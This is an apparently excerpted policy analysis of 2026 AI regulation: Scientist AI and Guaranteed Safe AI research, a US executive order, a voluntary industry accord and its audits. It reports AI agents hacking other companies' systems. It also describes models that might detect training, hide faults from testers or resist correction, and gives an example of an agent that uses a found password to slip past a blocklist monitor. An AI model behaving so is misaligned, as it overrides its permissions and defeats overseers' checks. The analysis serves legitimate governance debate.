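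LawZero's research page describes an experiment on existing models from three families. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained. This is a warning to anyone who relies on tests, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

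LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Even if the demonstration succeeds, LawZero could still be far from a guardrail that can check the most capable agents. It began with about $30 million, a fraction of the cost of training one frontier model. Bengio told the Guardian, as TRT World reported, that he hoped to prove the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for full-scale training.

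In early 2023, Yoshua Bengio had "no notion of how we could fix the problem", but by January 2026 he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible, as he told Fortune (2026). His change of mind is some evidence that Scientist AI is promising. A regulator would need more, such as a working system that independent researchers had tried hard to break.

### What regulators could use

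Either programme could help a regulator in several ways if it succeeded:

| Use in regulation | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a licence | A proof that the system stays below a set level of risk | A guardrail that predicts harm accurately in independent trials |
| Release condition for a ban | A world model and a specification broad enough for general AI | A guardrail at least as capable as the agents it checks |
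| Permitted class of systems | Narrow systems with proven limits | Predictors trained without rewards for outcomes |

Only narrow systems with proven limits are ready for use now. Regulators could permit them without waiting for a safe general AI design. These systems would include some useful industrial and medical software, but not the general assistants most people use.

Permitting a class of predictors is attractive because an inspector could examine how a developer trained a model without having to explain everything the model had learned. But a user could ask a predictor which action was most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, and ask again. A little software could automate those steps, making the predictor part of an agent. The law would therefore have to regulate what people connect to the predictor as well as how developers train it.

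A law that allowed powerful agents only behind a Scientist AI guardrail would in effect ban them until the guardrail existed. Legislators should avoid naming Guaranteed Safe AI or Scientist AI in a law, since both might fail while another approach succeeded. They can leave the choice of design open, as Congress did in 1970 when it let carmakers choose their own devices.

### If neither succeeds in time

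Dalrymple thinks machines could do most economically valuable work better and more cheaply than people within five years. Neither programme has published a result suggesting it will have a safe general AI by then. If governments fund the research and do nothing else, companies will probably build the riskier systems first.

Advocates should therefore ask for both public research funding and restrictions that officials can enforce before the research succeeds, such as waiting periods and limits on the computing power companies use for automated AI research. The funding should go to several approaches, because nobody knows which will work. Some of it could fund the narrower products of Guaranteed Safe AI, such as secure chips and software, which would be useful even if the larger goal proved unreachable.

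Actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, deserve the tightest restrictions. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the measures Britain still needs, along with a power to stop dangerous AI and controls on training, internal use and containment. A government could begin work on all of these before a safe design is finished, though officials would still have to judge when to use the power to stop dangerous AI.

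If both programmes failed for many years, the restrictions could start to resemble a permanent ban. A legislature could guard against this by voting every few years on whether to keep the restrictions, after researchers report what they have learned. It should not set them to expire on the date it expects the research to succeed, because existing designs would be no safer if the research failed.

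## Voluntary controls without licensing: the White House approach of 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration asked AI companies to voluntarily show the government their strongest models and let outsiders check their safeguards, rather than imposing a ban or licensing. Supporters argue that when nobody knows what a safe general AI looks like, companies will learn more by building systems and correcting them than legislators can by writing rules.

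### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Officials measure that skill with a classified test.

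A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who would use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Press accounts, including Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), described the 30 days as coming before public release. The order's wording could give officials more than 30 days before public release, since the partners get the model before the public does.

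The order gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming during those 30 days. Its section on frontier models says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That wording prevents agencies from reading a licensing requirement into the order, but Congress could still create one. The order also selects models only by their cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking.

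An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and companies lobbied for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The White House cancelled a signing planned for May after David Sacks reportedly phoned Trump to warn that the order would slow innovation and help China. Sam Altman said the final order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre called it a step in the right direction, but wanted the government to be able to block systems that threaten national security.

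Agencies had 60 days to work out the details with the companies. In early August the largest developers met officials at the White House to discuss the resulting framework, but the government kept it private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A month later a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation).

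### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

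The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
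2. An internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a common test. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as proof that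 the companies were accepting responsibility.

A company can therefore train and release any model it likes under the accord, whether or not there is evidence that the model is safe. Anyone who thinks a model is dangerous has to persuade the company's managers or directors.

### What the auditor checks

An auditor can do this job without a safe design to compare the model with. The company decides the purpose of each control, and the auditor checks whether the control achieves it. Even an auditor who knows nothing about how the model works can discover that its monitoring software was switched off for a week or that nobody reads the alerts. Such lapses are common in most industries, so the audits could prevent some accidents.

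But a dangerous model can pass an audit. Suppose a company worries its coding agents will break into other computers. It lists 200 suspicious commands, installs software to block them, and sets a target of blocking 99%. The auditor plants 1,000 instances of these commands among the agents' ordinary work. The software blocks 996, employees investigate every alert within an hour, and the board committee receives a clean report.

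Later an agent finds a customer's password in a file it is allowed to read, and uses the password to break into the customer's private network. All the controls work as the company intended, but the software raises no alarm because logging in is not on the list.

A good auditor might complain that the list was too short. The first layer gives some grounds for this complaint, because the controls are supposed to *ensure* that models do not hack, which is close to one of Stuart Russell's red lines. No company can currently ensure this, so an auditor who took the word literally would have to fail every signatory. Auditors could instead pass them all by holding each company only to its own targets, and they are more likely to do so because each company hires its own auditor.

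### The case for building first

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, argued for legislative humility in January 2026, before the order or the accord existed. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) complained that many bills treat AI as a single, unchanging technology, so their definitions may not fit the next generation of models. Legislators in Utah and Washington, for instance, wanted AI companion apps to remind users that they were using AI, in some cases every hour. Nobody knew whether the reminders would help, and they might lead users to ignore important warnings too.

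The administration has put more weight on speed. The June order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said of the contest with China that "there's only going to be one winner", according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. He added that nobody could invest on the necessary scale if they needed approval from 50 states.

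The case against licensing has four parts. Legislators cannot write a good standard for a system its own makers do not understand. Developers find out which safeguards work by trying them on real models and fixing the ones that fail, so an authority that withholds approval until safeguards are proven may prevent the trials needed to prove them. (Dean Ball used a similar argument against a ban.) Any rule legislators do write will soon be out of date. Finally, foreign companies may go ahead while American ones wait for permission.

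The first two parts are the most persuasive. Researchers did learn from the failures of 2026, and the accord's promise about hacking is a response to them. But the failures were partly foreseeable. Russell had put breaking into other computers on his list of forbidden acts in 2023, when no model could do it well. Developers learned from experience how agents would break in and cooperate, which engineers need to know to build a defence, but a legislator could have named the danger without that experience.

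Learning which rules work also depends on someone collecting and sharing evidence. Frazier wants laws to require data collection and to include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. But the White House kept its review framework private, and the accord sends the auditors' reports to each company's board rather than to the public. Letting states try different rules is another way to learn what works, but the December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

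The argument that rules go out of date is a stronger objection to rigid rules than to compulsory ones. The June order lets officials change the classified test and the threshold without asking Congress, and a binding law could give a regulator the same freedom.

A review before release delays customers more than researchers, because a company can work on its next model while officials test the finished one. Even the 90 days in the original draft would probably have reduced the American lead over China only slightly. The fear of losing the race is a better argument against rules that slow research itself.

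### Failures that people can survive

Learning from failure works only if people can correct the mistake afterwards, as they could after the break-ins of 2026. The case for building first depends on people being able to correct later failures too.

As a made-up example, suppose a developer releases 20 models in succession, each with a 10% chance of containing a serious new fault. Most faults first cause a small incident, and the developer then fixes them. The rest cause a catastrophe with no warning.

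| Chance of a serious fault in each model | Share of faults that give no warning | Chance of a catastrophe over 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% |
| 2% | 50% | 18% |

In the last row, the developer has learned enough to make faults five times rarer, but the risk is still higher than in the first row because a larger share of faults give no warning. That share could well rise as models become more capable, since a model that can hide a fault from its testers, or resist correction, is less likely to reveal it in a small incident. Records of past incidents cannot show whether the share will rise, because they come from weaker models.

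Anthropic, which signed the accord, has acknowledged that some failures might be beyond repair. In a leaked share prospectus, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited by Basu.

Companies must also act on the warnings they do get. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committees might have helped if someone had brought them the warnings and the directors had been willing to overrule the executives.

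Frazier's position allows more regulation than the White House has adopted. He would let people build most AI, which he calls "Boring AI", without permission, and reserve government intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". When he wrote that, defenders of voluntary controls could reasonably say that loss of control was speculative. Since the attack on Hugging Face, unauthorised hacking by frontier models has been a proven risk, so his test seems to allow a binding rule against it.

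The test is much less suitable for an irreversible catastrophe, because there would be no proof until the catastrophe happened, and neither a sunset clause nor better data would help afterwards. Anyone who puts the chance of such an event at even a few per cent would want to require approval before the most dangerous steps, and could still leave the rest of the industry alone.

Representative Lori Trahan has proposed something in between, which *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes at length. She accepts that the federal government cannot verify every model itself. She wants it to accredit private organisations to do this, require the largest companies to submit to their audits, and let regulators enforce and update the requirements. She argues that companies whose products could reshape the future should not be "operating on the honor system".

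### Steps towards enforcement

The White House has tightened its approach a little since September. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report should appear around February 2027. In October the force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

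It is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson has warned that companies may cite safety to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, but both he and Trump say the government will enforce existing laws. A company that publicly signed the accord and then ignored it might be open to a charge of deception, which would give the promises some legal force. As with California's SB 53, the company would be liable for breaking its promises rather than for building an unsafe system.

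The June order's instructions on criminal law are less useful against developers. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

On 3 December the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for having standards to audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

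The companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and have acknowledged that audit standards still need work, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026). Their meetings carry legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

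Legislatures may make parts of the accord compulsory. Illinois already requires safety audits, and in October California enacted a process for validating AI auditors. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, much as the accord does.
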